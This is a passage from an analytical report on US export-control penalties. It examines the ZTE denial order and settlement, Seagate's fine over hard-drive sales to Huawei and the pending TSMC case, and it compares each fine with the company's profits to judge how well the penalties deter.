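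The effect was so large because ZTE could not easily replace its American suppliers. They provided an estimated 25% to 30% of the components in its products, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. ZTE's smartphones used Qualcomm chips and Corning glass. A phone or base station needs all its parts, so losing a quarter of them can stop production.

The American suppliers lost a customer too. ZTE spent RMB 76.1 billion on the goods and services it sold in 2017. If all of that went on components, and 25% to 30% of them by value were American, US firms sold ZTE $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion of parts that year. Three months without those sales would cost them $700 million to $850 million in revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because ZTE's costs also included labour and other expenses, and some orders may only have been postponed.

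Trading in ZTE's shares had stopped while its operations were at a standstill, so the share price is little help in measuring the harm. On 12 June, after agreeing terms with BIS, the company announced that trading would resume. Its accounts are a better guide, as revenue fell 57%, from RMB 27.5 billion in the first quarter of 2018 to RMB 11.9 billion in the second.

### Trump's intervention and the June agreement

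On 13 May, four days after ZTE announced the halt, President Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business quickly. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote, adding that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. The law firm Thompson Hine notes that he acted against the advice of US law enforcement and intelligence officials. He announced his aim before BIS had reached any new agreement with ZTE, which can't have helped the American negotiators.

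Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, which both sides signed on 7 June, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, with a third party holding the money until the conditions for its release were met. ZTE had 30 days to replace its entire board and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or above, although BIS could grant exemptions. It also had to dismiss any executive responsible for the earlier violations or the false letters, and could not rehire anyone it dismissed.

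BIS also gained much stronger supervision of ZTE. It would choose a special compliance coordinator, whom ZTE would pay for ten years and only BIS could remove. The coordinator would have at least six staff and access to ZTE's personnel, records and buildings, and would report equally to BIS and to ZTE's leadership. Inspections in China to check where goods had gone no longer had to follow an understanding between the American and Chinese commerce ministries. Such a coordinator could have caught the lie about bonuses sooner, since BIS had learned of it only after sending a written request.

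The agreement included another suspended denial order, this time for ten years, and ZTE gave up any right to an administrative appeal if BIS activated it. AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever* reproduces an announcement in which Ross defended the deal and called the penalty the largest BIS had ever levied. The Commerce Department argued that it could detect violations much faster with compliance officers inside the company.

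Ross's total of $2.29 billion combines the $892 million from 2017, the new $1 billion and the $400 million in escrow. ZTE had paid $1.89 billion of this, and it could recover the escrow money if it keeps to the terms. The new agreement also replaced the $300 million suspended in 2017, so ZTE never paid that sum.

The escrow improves on the earlier suspended fine. In 2017 ZTE kept the $300 million, and BIS would have had to collect it after a breach. The $400 million sits in an American bank, which must hand over the money as soon as it receives BIS's order. BIS may also take only part of it. The 2017 order made the whole $300 million due after a breach, but under the 2018 terms BIS could, for example, charge ZTE $10 million for a late audit and leave the other $390 million in escrow as security. A penalty that BIS can adjust to the offence is easier to use than one that shuts down the company.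 The escrow also costs ZTE money even if the company fully complies. If ZTE could earn 5% a year on the $400 million elsewhere, it loses $20 million a year, less any interest the account pays.

The ban stayed in force until ZTE had paid. The law firm Akin Gump warned exporters in *Commerce Department Signs New Agreement with ZTE Lifting Denial Order* (2018) that anyone who dealt with ZTE during the ban could still be punished after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted it. BIS ended the ban on 13 July 2018, 89 days after it began and shortly after ZTE put the $400 million in escrow. BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) confirmed both payments and left the suspended ban in place.

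Congress tried to reverse the deal. Senators Schumer and Van Hollen, both Democrats, joined the Republicans Cotton and Rubio on an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have restored the penalties. It would also have barred federal agencies from buying ZTE's equipment or services and from subsidising the company with grants or loans. Thompson Hine thought the President would probably veto such a measure, and was unsure whether supporters had the votes to override him. The act that Trump signed in August 2018 kept restrictions on federal purchases from ZTE but did not restore the denial order. A harsher penalty had support in both parties, but not enough for Congress to impose it over the President's objection.

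### The cost of the ban beside the fines

The figures below, from ZTE's accounts, allow a comparison of the two kinds of penalty. They are in billions of yuan. Profit before one-off items leaves out exceptional gains and expenses, including the fines.

| Year | Revenue | Profit before one-off items | Other non-operating expenses | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 101.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 | −2.4 |
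| 2017 | 108.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | 85.5 | −3.4 | 6.9 | −7.0 |

ZTE appears to have recorded the 2017 settlement in its 2016 accounts, where other non-operating expenses rose to about the size of the $892 million payment. The settlement turned a profitable year into a loss, but it did not damage the underlying business. Revenue grew by 7% in 2017, and ZTE returned to profit. In 2018, the year of the ban, revenue fell by 21%.

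The ban accounts for only part of the 2018 loss. In a statement on its 2018 results, ZTE attributed the loss to the $1 billion penalty as well as to operating losses and provisions arising from the halt. The loss also included an impairment of about RMB 1.1 billion on ZTE's stake in the phone maker Nubia, according to Telecompaper's *ZTE confirms FY loss of CNY 7 billion, sees return to profit* (2019). The quarterly figures, again in billions of yuan, help to separate the effect of the fine from that of the ban.

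| Quarter of 2018 | Revenue | Profit before one-off items | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 27.5 | −0.03 | −5.4 |
| April to June | 11.9 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| July to September | 19.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| October to December | 26.7 | −1.1 | 0.3 |

ZTE's largest loss was in the first quarter, which ended two weeks before the ban began. ZTE nearly broke even that quarter before one-off items, so most of the loss must come from recording the June penalty in that quarter's accounts. In the second quarter, when the ban was in force for all but two weeks, ZTE lost RMB 2.4 billion, almost entirely from ordinary business. Revenue was still well below normal in the third quarter but had nearly recovered by the fourth.

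ZTE's profit before one-off items fell by RMB 4.3 billion (about $640 million) from 2017 to 2018, which is one estimate of what the ban cost. Gross profit, a broader measure equal to revenue minus the cost of the goods and services sold, fell by RMB 5.8 billion (about $870 million), but ZTE recovered some of that by spending less on research and sales. Both estimates assume that 2018 would otherwise have resembled 2017. On that assumption, the ban cost ZTE roughly $7 million to $10 million a day while it lasted.

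The 89 days of exclusion cost ZTE somewhat less money than the 2017 settlement, and less than the $1 billion it paid to end the ban. The denial order was so threatening because it could have lasted seven years. ZTE's willingness to pay $1 billion, tie up another $400 million and dismiss its leadership suggests how much it feared that. If the full ban had destroyed the company, shareholders would have lost at least the $4.7 billion of equity on the books, unless they recovered something by selling the assets.

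The false letters cost ZTE about $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion, counting both the $1 billion and the lost profit. That is about twice what ZTE paid for six years of illegal sales and the attempt to cover them up.

### Strongest sanction or empty threat

Supporters of the ban can argue that it changed ZTE more than the fine did. After the record fine in 2017, ZTE kept most of its managers and went on lying to BIS. Within eight weeks of losing its American suppliers, it had agreed to replace its board and let an American-chosen coordinator inspect its business for a decade. A fine would probably not have achieved that. The 2016 listing also supports their case, since ZTE made its first admission after a cutoff of only 16 days.

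Critics see the ban as a threat the government could not sustain. The President intervened 28 days into the seven-year ban, citing the harm it was doing to ZTE. A company could conclude that the more damage a ban does, the sooner someone powerful will ask for its removal. BIS had also restored ZTE's access to American goods soon after the 2016 listing. The US government did not keep the company cut off for more than three months on either occasion.

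The suspended ban also failed to deter ZTE in 2017. The company accepted it in March and sent a false letter in July. Whether ZTE's managers doubted the threat or did not think about it, this suggests that even a very severe threat may not keep a company honest.

But a company that expects any future ban to end after three months, and expects to pay as much as ZTE did, still stands to lose $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion. Against the $140 million that the Iranian contracts might have earned, that loss gives a break-even probability of 7% to 9%, about half the figure for the 2017 settlement. So even a ban that everyone expects to be brief can deter more than the fine did, provided that the government is at least half as likely to impose it as it would be to impose the fine. This result depends on the $1 billion that ZTE paid to have the ban lifted. A government in more of a hurry to rescue a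 company might accept much less, and the lost profit alone would deter less than the $892 million fine.

The case therefore supports using a supply cutoff to force a company to accept terms. It is much weaker evidence about keeping a cutoff in place for years, because the government has never done that to ZTE. It also doesn't show whether the government would have kept the ban after a more serious breach. Destroying a large company is harder to defend when the offense is failing to punish employees than when it is a new shipment of weapons technology, and Trump's decision may have depended on his negotiations with China at the time.

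### ZTE since 2018

The criminal case outlasted the ban. The U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Pleads Guilty for Violating U.S. Sanctions* describes the March 2017 plea before Judge Ed Kinkeade in Texas, who placed ZTE on three years' probation with a monitor. In October 2018 he extended the probation and the monitor's term by two years because of the false statements about discipline. He later considered allegations of visa fraud involving a former research director at ZTE's American business but imposed no further punishment, and the probation ended in March 2022.

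Later US measures have mostly restricted ZTE's sales in America rather than its access to American parts. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, named ZTE a national security threat and stopped carriers from using federal subsidies to buy its equipment. In 2022 it adopted rules against approving new ZTE telecoms equipment for sale in the United States. These measures do not punish ZTE for breaking export controls, and they do not threaten its factories the way the denial order did.

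ZTE is still in business. Its chair, Fang Rong, wrote in ZTE's *2025 Annual Results Announcement* (2026) that revenue had returned to growth in 2025, though profitability was under pressure, and the board proposed a cash dividend. The ten-year probation in ZTE's agreement with BIS began on 8 June 2018. Until June 2028, the $400 million stays in escrow unless BIS claims it for a violation, and BIS can activate a new ten-year ban.

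## Seagate: a $300 million fine on $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei

ZTE hid its sales to Iran, but Seagate, one of the world's three makers of hard disk drives, announced that it would keep selling to Huawei. On 14 September 2020, a month after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to standard products made abroad, a rival told an industry conference that it had stopped supplying Huawei and could not resume without a licence. Seagate's finance chief said the same day that he saw no particular restriction on selling to Huawei and did not think Seagate needed a licence.

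Seagate kept selling to Huawei for another year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC and Seagate Singapore International Headquarters*, issued in April 2023, fined it for 429 violations between August 2020 and September 2021. The violations involved 7,420,496 drives worth $1,104,732,205, or about $149 a drive. The shipments included one of a single drive worth $131 and one of 211,840 drives worth $47 million.

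### The only supplier left

The other two makers, Western Digital and Toshiba, stopped selling to Huawei, and by mid-September 2020 Seagate was its only source of hard drives. In December Seagate and Huawei signed a three-year agreement that gave Seagate priority over any other supplier. A Huawei executive wrote that Seagate had "well seized the opportunity". Seagate's hard-drive sales to Huawei exceeded $600 million in 2020, up from less than $400 million in 2019. Under a second agreement, signed in March 2021, Huawei promised to buy at least 5.2 million drives that year.

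Seagate financed much of this growth by letting Huawei pay later. Between January and September 2021, it approved temporary credit lines of $280 million, $350 million, $185 million and $230 million, on top of a permanent line of $120 million. BIS puts the temporary lines at more than $1 billion in total, but at least one replaced an earlier one, so Huawei may never have owed that much at once.

Seagate could not make drives fast enough to satisfy Huawei. In December 2020 a senior manager explained that Seagate had cut the volume for an American customer and "moved supply to support China". The next month, staff warned that Huawei was close to halting a production line for lack of drives. Seagate then discussed giving Huawei drives scheduled for other customers.

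### Whether the rule covered the drives

Seagate knew that its customer was Huawei, which satisfied the rule's customer test. The dispute was over the product test, which depends on the technology behind the factory's equipment. According to BIS, Seagate wrongly thought it had to examine only the last stage of manufacturing.

BIS looked at the whole process and found American technology in two earlier steps. A laser system inspected the disks for pits, bumps and particles, and other machines etched and deposited thin films to make the heads that read and write data. Orrick's *$300 Million Seagate Export Control Penalty Shows New, Aggressive China-Trade Enforcement* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, notes that this equipment was only lightly controlled. Seagate could therefore have bought the machines with few restrictions and still have been unable to sell Huawei what it made with them.

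Seagate disclosed in October 2022 that BIS had sent it a proposed charging letter. It still maintained that the drives were not subject to US export rules and said it believed it had complied with the law, according to Export Compliance Daily. Six months later it admitted the conduct and gave up its right to a hearing, so no judge decided whether BIS was right.

BIS had the stronger argument, at least according to its own published explanation. When it issued the rule in August 2020, it wrote that any specified equipment involved in any stage of production counts as essential. An inspection machine used early in the process fits that description. On 27 January 2021 the supplier of the etching and deposition machines also notified Seagate that products made with them could need a licence if they went to Huawei, but Seagate kept shipping for another eight months.

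BIS nevertheless described the cause as a misreading of the rule, and it charged all 429 violations as prohibited conduct, which does not require proof of intent. In a later shareholder lawsuit, Seagate argued that BIS's guidance on investigating warning signs applies to unknown end users, whereas it knew exactly who was buying. The court refused to let Seagate appeal early on this point, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *In re Seagate Technology Holdings* (2025). It read the guidance as allowing a duty to inquire even where a company lacks actual knowledge of a violation.

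### An open secret

Investigators could have discovered the sales from public sources, without an informant. In February 2021 Deutsche Bank attributed Seagate's rising market share to its continued shipments to Huawei, and in March the investment firm Wedbush called the shipments common knowledge in the storage industry. Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee collected these statements in a report on the case, along with a Washington Times story of 17 March 2021 that the Commerce Department was investigating. On or about the day of that story, Seagate approved the $350 million credit line, the largest of the four, within minutes of the request.

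In May 2021 Senator Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, asked all three drive makers how they interpreted the rule. Seagate declined to answer. BIS would not tell his staff whether any drive maker had applied for a licence, and said investigations could take up to five years. Seagate's last charged shipment was on 29 September. Five days later Seagate officials told Wicker's staff that the company had never applied for a licence and had stopped shipping. Seagate had approved another $230 million of credit for Huawei less than two weeks before that last shipment, so it may have decided quite suddenly to stop.

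The staff published their report on 26 October 2021. BIS announced the fine on 19 April 2023, 31 months after the finance chief's public statement and almost 19 months after the last shipment covered by the charges.

Because Seagate had announced its intentions, the chance of discovery, d, was close to one. The main uncertainty was q, the chance that BIS would decide the sales were illegal and punish Seagate. A company that hides its sales might also escape discovery, so a fine large enough to deter open violations may be too small to deter secret ones.

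### The fine against the profit

BIS could have fined Seagate about $2.2 billion, twice the value of the drives. The actual fine of $300 million gives a penalty ratio of 0.27. BIS defended the amount by saying it was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's net profit on the sales. That estimate must therefore be below $150 million, or 13.6% of the value of the drives, which puts the break-even probability below one half.

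BIS did not publish its calculation, but Seagate's accounts allow a rough check. Seagate (2023) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the nine months to 1 April 2022, with a net profit of $1.37 billion and a gross margin of 30%. At the company's overall net margin, the Huawei sales would have earned a net profit of $168 million, somewhat above BIS's limit. But the nine months overlap with only the last three months of the illegal sales, and Seagate may have earned less in the year before. BIS's estimate is plausible as a measure of net profit.

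Gross margin, the price of a drive minus the cost of making it, is a better measure than net profit of what Seagate gained by breaking the rule. Net profit also deducts a share of research, administration and interest costs, most of which Seagate would have paid even without Huawei's orders. Even gross margin may understate the gain, because it normally deducts depreciation on factories that Seagate already owned.

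The table shows how much the choice matters. The last column uses a lower value for the fine, explained below, to account for the delay in paying it.

| Measure of gain | Margin | Gain on the Huawei sales | Break-even probability, $300 million fine | Break-even probability, allowing for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's estimate of net profit | under 13.6% | under $150 million | under 50% | under 74% |
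| Seagate's overall net margin | 15.2% | $168 million | 56% | 82% |
| Seagate's overall operating margin | 17.7% | $195 million | 65% | 96% |
| Seagate's overall gross margin | 30% | $331 million | None is high enough | None is high enough |

At the 30% gross margin, Seagate would have come out $31 million ahead even if it had been certain of the fine.

That overstates the gain if Seagate could have sold some of the drives to other customers. Each drive it took from the American customer may have added almost nothing to its profit. If Seagate could have sold 55% of the drives elsewhere at the same price, its gain would have fallen from $331 million to about $150 million, the upper limit of BIS's estimate. Seagate likely did divert some drives, because they were in short supply in early 2021. But 55% seems high, because Western Digital and Toshiba also had drives they could no longer sell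 to Huawei and would have competed for the same customers. The gain is therefore more likely to have been between $150 million and $331 million than below $150 million, and the break-even probability was probably well over one half.

### What the only violator gains

Seagate's gain was so large partly because its competitors obeyed the rule. At the 2019 rate, Seagate would have sold Huawei at most about $415 million of drives in the twelve and a half months from mid-September 2020, but it sold $1.1 billion. At a 30% gross margin, the extra sales raised its gross profit from about $125 million to $331 million. Some of the increase may have come from Huawei buying more drives, but Senate staff estimated that Huawei spent only around $800 million a year on them, so much of it must have been business that the other two makers had given up.

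Deutsche Bank put Seagate's share of the world market at 51% in the last quarter of 2020, up five percentage points from the previous quarter. The Senate staff also cite a figure of about 43% for mid-2021, so either the gain did not last or the two figures measure different things. Seagate also hoped the extra sales would last more than a year. The December agreement was to run for three years and promised Huawei access to Seagate's newest technology, which might have tied the two companies to each other for longer.

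The rule also applied to Western Digital and Toshiba, so they would not have recovered Huawei's orders if Seagate had stopped selling to it. They complain that they gave up a large customer to obey the law while a competitor that ignored it grew. If that happens often, the next company will be less willing to stop selling before its competitors do.

The same temptation would arise under a chip-production quota. A foundry that exceeded its limit while the others kept to theirs could sell to the customers they turned away. A fine proportional to sales would rise with the extra volume, but the foundry's gain would rise faster if scarcity also let it charge more per chip. BIS did not allege that Seagate raised its prices.

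### Paying over five years

Seagate owes the fine in 20 quarterly instalments of $15 million, from October 2023 to July 2028. By the end of October 2026, 13 of them, or $195 million, had fallen due. If money is worth 2% a quarter to Seagate, the value of the instalments one quarter before the first payment is

$15 million × (1 − 1.02⁻²⁰) / 0.02 ≈ $245 million.

Paying in instalments reduces the value of the fine by about 18% at a discount rate of 2% a quarter. That rate may be slightly high, since in early 2023 Seagate was paying $81 million of interest a quarter on about $6 billion of debt, or 1.4%. At 1.4%, the instalments are worth about $260 million. The order also provides for interest on terms set out in a separate notice, and the reduction would be smaller if Seagate had to pay interest on instalments paid on time.

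At a discount rate of 2% a quarter, the instalments were worth about $204 million in March 2021, the middle of the period of illegal sales. The last column of the table uses this figure, which lowers the penalty ratio from 0.27 to 0.18.

BIS did not say why it let Seagate pay in instalments, but the company's finances in 2023 may explain it. Demand had collapsed. At the end of March, Seagate had $766 million in cash, and its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1 billion. Paying $300 million at once would have taken 39% of its cash. Even so, Seagate paid $145 million in dividends that quarter, nearly ten times one instalment.

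The fine was also modest relative to Seagate's revenue. The company's April 2023 forecast implied sales of about $7.5 billion for the year to June, so the fine was about 4% of revenue in a bad year. In the nine months to April 2022, sales had run at around $12 billion a year, and the fine would have been 2.5% of that.

Seagate's share price is weak evidence of how investors judged the fine, because other bad news came out at the same time. The Rosen Law Firm, which represents shareholders, notes that the shares fell $2.44, or 3.88%, during trading on 20 April 2023, the day after BIS announced the penalty. With 207 million shares, that is a loss of about $505 million in market value, more than the fine. But Seagate also announced job cuts that day and reported a quarterly loss of $433 million, of which the fine accounted for $300 million. The shares also fell nearly 8% in October 2022, when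 Seagate disclosed the proposed charges, but the company reported a 26% drop in hard-drive sales at the same time.

### The audits and the suspended ban

Seagate had to arrange three audits of its compliance with the foreign direct product rules. An outside consultant carried out the first, which was due in May 2024. Seagate does the other two itself, with reports due in May 2026 and July 2027. It must send BIS the documents on any violation found in the audits. This is far lighter supervision than ZTE accepted in 2018.

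BIS also imposed a five-year denial order but suspended it. If Seagate misses a payment or an audit, BIS can activate the order and cancel the company's existing export licences. But another illegal sale to Huawei would not trigger the order, unlike a new violation under ZTE's 2017 settlement. BIS would have to bring a new case against Seagate. The suspended order therefore serves mainly to make Seagate pay the fine and complete the audits.

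Activating the suspended denial order would also harm Seagate's customers. Seagate is one of only three companies that make hard drives, and it held close to half of the market, so customers could not easily replace it.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

Shareholders started suing Seagate in July 2023. They claimed that the company, its chief executive Dave Mosley and its finance chief Gianluca Romano had misled them about whether the Huawei sales were legal and how much Seagate depended on those sales. The court dismissed the first complaint in August 2024 but let part of an amended one go ahead in May 2025. It gave final approval to a $175 million settlement on 17 November 2026, according to *In re Seagate Technology Holdings plc Securities Litigation*, a case history by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, one of the law firms that represented the shareholders.

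In Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026), Seagate and the other defendants maintain that their conduct was proper at all times. That is hard to reconcile with what Seagate admitted to BIS three years earlier, although the BIS settlement allows the company to argue its legal position in other lawsuits as long as it does not contradict the admission.

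Seagate set aside $105 million for the settlement and expected its insurers to pay the other $70 million or so, according to Reuters' *Seagate reaches $175 million settlement of shareholder claims it concealed sales* (2026). With the fine, that brings the company's cost to $405 million, or 0.37 times the sales. The gross profit was $331 million, so the break-even probability is 82%, before any allowance for delay.

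A government cannot rely on this extra cost. It compensates investors for allegedly misleading statements, so a privately owned or state-owned chipmaker would probably avoid it. It also did not fall on the people who approved the sales. BIS imposed no penalty on individual managers, and Mosley and Romano still held their posts when the company settled with its shareholders.

### A warning or a discount

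BIS presented the case as a warning. The $300 million was its largest administrative penalty in a case without a criminal prosecution, and Matthew Axelrod, then its head of enforcement, called the settlement a "clarion call" to companies. O'Melveny's *Unparalleled $300 Million Civil Penalty for Export Control Violations* (2023) described it as the Biden administration's strongest signal yet that it would enforce export controls. Orrick wrote that many suppliers could no longer assume, as they had for decades, that their foreign-made products were safe from US enforcement unless obviously covered. Law firms have a commercial interest in emphasizing such risks, but the point is sound. After April 2023 no manufacturer could plausibly claim that BIS would look only at the last stage of production, so the fine probably raised companies' estimate of q even if its size did not frighten them.

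The day before the fine, BIS changed its policy on reporting violations. Paul, Weiss' *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate for Export Control Violations* (2023) explains that a company that deliberately fails to report its own significant violation can expect a harsher penalty, and that a company whose tip about another firm leads to a penalty can now earn credit towards any future case of its own. Rivals are well placed to supply such tips, since Western Digital and Toshiba would have known better than anyone that Huawei was still getting drives from somewhere.

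The opposite view is that Seagate got a large discount. The Senate staff believed that Seagate had weighed the likely penalties against the profits of a near-monopoly and decided to keep shipping, but they produced no internal document showing this. Their best evidence is a July 2021 filing in which Seagate warned investors that regulators might not accept its interpretation of the rules, so it knew of the risk while it was still shipping. If Seagate did make that calculation, it was not clearly wrong, even after the fine.

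The fine was only 14% of the legal maximum, and uncertainty about the law can hardly explain why it was so low. If BIS had expected a win at a hearing to bring the full $2.2 billion, accepting $300 million would have made sense only if it put its chance of winning at about one in seven. More likely, BIS never thought the maximum was realistic, either because Seagate could not have paid it or because the company had misread the rule rather than hidden its sales. Paul, Weiss lists several facts that probably increased the fine, including the growth in Seagate's sales after the other makers withdrew and the supplier's notice that Seagate ignored.

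A fine equal to the value of the sales, half the maximum, would have lowered the break-even probability to 30% based on gross margin and to under 14% based on BIS's own estimate of profit. Seagate could not have paid $1.1 billion at once in 2023, but BIS had already accepted payment over five years and could have spread a larger fine over a longer period.

Western Digital and Toshiba complicate both views. They sold similar products to Huawei but stopped in September 2020, before BIS had imposed a fine this large under the Huawei rule. They may have feared the maximum fine or a ban, or they may have read the rule correctly and followed it. Either way, two of the three companies complied without an earlier fine of this size to deter them, and the size of the fine mattered most for Seagate, which was willing to take the risk.

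## TSMC: an unresolved case over dies found in Huawei processors

Seagate knew that its customer was Huawei, whereas TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, says it has not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Yet dies from TSMC's factories ended up in Huawei's AI processors, apparently through Sophgo, a Chinese design company. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. By early December 2026 no charge, fine or settlement had become public.

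### The teardown and what followed

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made the components, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator. That month TSMC notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. It also stopped shipments to Sophgo.

The die is physical evidence, and nobody seriously disputes that TSMC made it. Sophgo's involvement is less certain. TSMC's annual reports name neither the customer nor the restricted company. Unnamed people told Reuters that the die matched a design TSMC had made for Sophgo, in a story Claims Journal reprinted as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*.

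Sophgo denied in October 2024 having any business relationship with Huawei. Its denial and TSMC's could both be narrowly true if another company passed the dies on. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, though a listing does not prove what a company did. According to the Taipei Times, the government also added PowerAir, a Singapore company, after the South China Morning Post reported concerns that PowerAir had helped divert the dies.

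Between the teardown and the listing, Commerce sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping AI chips of seven nanometres or smaller to Chinese customers from 11 November 2024. (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced technology.) Nover, in *The US tells TSMC to cut off China*, quotes an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group who thought TSMC had either obtained licences for the earlier sales or broken the rules and been caught.

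Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million of the newer 910Cs. Those figures add up if a 910B contains one such die and a 910C contains two. Neither TSMC nor BIS has confirmed a number.

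Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. They argued that Huawei's stock of TSMC dies sustained this output while SMIC, China's largest foundry, was still struggling to make dies itself. A fine on TSMC would not take any of those processors out of use.

### The source of the $1 billion figure

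Reuters attributes the figure to two unnamed people. The Japan Times, which carried the same story, says they were familiar with the matter and describes the figure as what TSMC might pay to settle. The two people based it on the legal maximum penalty of twice the transaction value. The Commerce Department declined to comment. TSMC's spokesperson said the company was committed to obeying the law and was cooperating. Reuters could not determine what the Trump administration would do or when.

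Other writers have since repeated the number with more confidence than the original story supports. Eight days after the story appeared, Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", which was wrong, and described the sum as twice TSMC's profit instead of twice its sales. They also put Sophgo's purchases at about $500 million, which may be an independent estimate or half of the reported fine.

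John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), used the $500 million figure in a letter to BIS on 6 August 2026, but he cited the same article, so his letter does not corroborate the amount. The letter does suggest that the case was still open 16 months after the Reuters story, because Moolenaar wrote that TSMC "now faces a potential $1 billion penalty".

TSMC's annual report for 2025 also describes the matter as open, repeating that the company notified the authorities in October 2024 and has been answering their requests for information and documents since. It warns that TSMC could be found to have violated export controls, and lists a patent dispute as the only material legal proceeding.

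BIS could still have taken a confidential step towards a penalty. It usually begins with a proposed charging letter, which sets out the dates and value of the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to reply. Seagate's letter became public because Seagate disclosed it, six months before the fine. TSMC might not disclose such a letter if it did not consider it a legal proceeding, or did not consider $1 billion material to a company that earned $55 billion in 2025.

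### About $170 a die

If $1 billion is twice the transaction value, TSMC sold the 2.9 million dies for about $500 million, or roughly $170 each.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check. In 2024 its revenue was $90.08 billion and it shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million 12-inch wafers, or about $7,000 of revenue per wafer. A wafer holds dozens of accelerator-sized dies. If 50 of them work and a seven-nanometre wafer costs $7,000 to $10,000, each working die would cost $140 to $200, and the whole supply $410 million to $580 million. The legal maximum penalty would be about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion.

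The same check suggests that Reuters' sources were describing the maximum fine, not a discounted settlement. At Seagate's ratio of penalty to sales, 0.27, a $1 billion fine would imply sales of $3.7 billion, or nearly $1,300 a die. At 50 working dies per wafer, that would be more than $63,000 a wafer, about nine times TSMC's average price. BIS could also reach $1 billion from smaller sales by charging several violations per shipment, though it rarely does so in cases that settle early.

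TSMC's gain is easier to estimate than Seagate's because its published margins are high and fairly steady. At its 2024 gross margin of 56.1%, sales of $500 million would have produced about $281 million in gross profit. The table compares that gain with three possible fines, of which only the first has been reported in the press.

| Possible fine | Penalty ratio | Equivalent in TSMC's 2025 net profit | Break-even probability |
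|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the reported figure | 2 | 6.6 days | 28% |
| $500 million, equal to the sales | 1 | 3.3 days | 56% |
| $136 million, at Seagate's ratio | 0.27 | 0.9 days | None is high enough |

A $1 billion fine would be less than a week's profit for TSMC but more than three times its profit on the unlawful order, which is the comparison that matters. The sales were small for TSMC too, and would have made up 0.6% of its 2024 revenue even if they had all fallen in that year. TSMC could pay the full legal maximum at once, whereas Seagate needed five years to pay 14% of its own. Senior managers may also give little attention to such small sales, so a penalty has to influence the people who accept orders.

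The customer stood to gain far more. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* puts the price of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system built from 384 Ascend 910Cs, at $8.2 million. That is about $21,000 per accelerator, including its share of the networking and other equipment. The two dies in each accelerator, at $170 each, account for 1.6% of that amount. At the same price, 1.05 million 910Cs would be worth $22 billion as finished systems, more than 20 times the reported fine.

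A customer in that position could afford to pay a foundry much more than the normal price. If it paid double, the foundry's sales would rise to $1 billion and its gain to $781 million, but the maximum fine would rise to $2 billion, so the break-even probability would increase only from 28% to 39%. It cannot exceed 50% if the whole payment appears on the invoice, because the maximum fine is twice the invoiced price and the gain is always less than that price. If the customer paid the extra $500 million secretly and BIS never found it, the maximum fine would stay at $1 billion and the break-even probability would be 78%. Nobody has alleged that TSMC received any premium.

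### What TSMC could have known

TSMC's defence is that a foundry knows little about what happens to its products. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, and many of them go into devices that other companies assemble and sell. It tells investors that this limits what it knows about end users, and that it may be unable to stop customers or third parties from diverting chips. In the 2025 report it adds that export controls often depend on a chip's performance, which a foundry may not be able to verify independently.

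TSMC's defence is stronger against a charge under the Huawei rule than against one under the separate control on advanced chips. The Huawei rule depends on what TSMC knew, and Sophgo may have lied convincingly. The control on advanced chips applies to any customer in China, and TSMC knew where Sophgo was based, so that charge would depend on what the chip could do.

Heim told Reuters that TSMC should not have made an AI chip for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that the chips would reach a firm such as Huawei. Moolenaar, who wants stricter rules, described a weaker obligation for foundries. He wrote that before 2025 a Chinese company or its front could simply lie to a foundry about a chip's specifications and end user.

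On the evidence so far, TSMC has a better excuse for not knowing where the dies went than for not knowing what they were. It had the design and made the dies, and an independent researcher could recognise their purpose. The size of the order was another reason to ask questions, since 2.9 million dies is enough for more than 1.8 million accelerators. But the public does not know what Sophgo told TSMC or what TSMC's engineers checked. BIS can impose a fine without proving intent, so those facts may affect the size of the fine more than whether BIS finds a violation.

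A penalty in this case would be only indirect evidence of how BIS treats deliberate cheating, and a light penalty would be weaker evidence than a heavy one. If BIS fined TSMC $1 billion even though it had been deceived, a foundry that cheated on purpose could expect at least as harsh a ratio. If BIS fined TSMC very little, a deliberate cheat could not count on the same treatment, because BIS might have reduced the fine for TSMC's early notice, cooperation and lack of intent.

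The case is more directly relevant to a foundry that has doubts about a customer. Suppose an order would earn a profit of $281 million, but if the customer is a front, there is a 50% chance that BIS will fine the foundry $1 billion. The expected fine on an order from a front is then $500 million, $219 million more than the profit. A $5 million inquiry that reliably exposed fronts would be worth its cost if the chance of a front exceeded about 2%.

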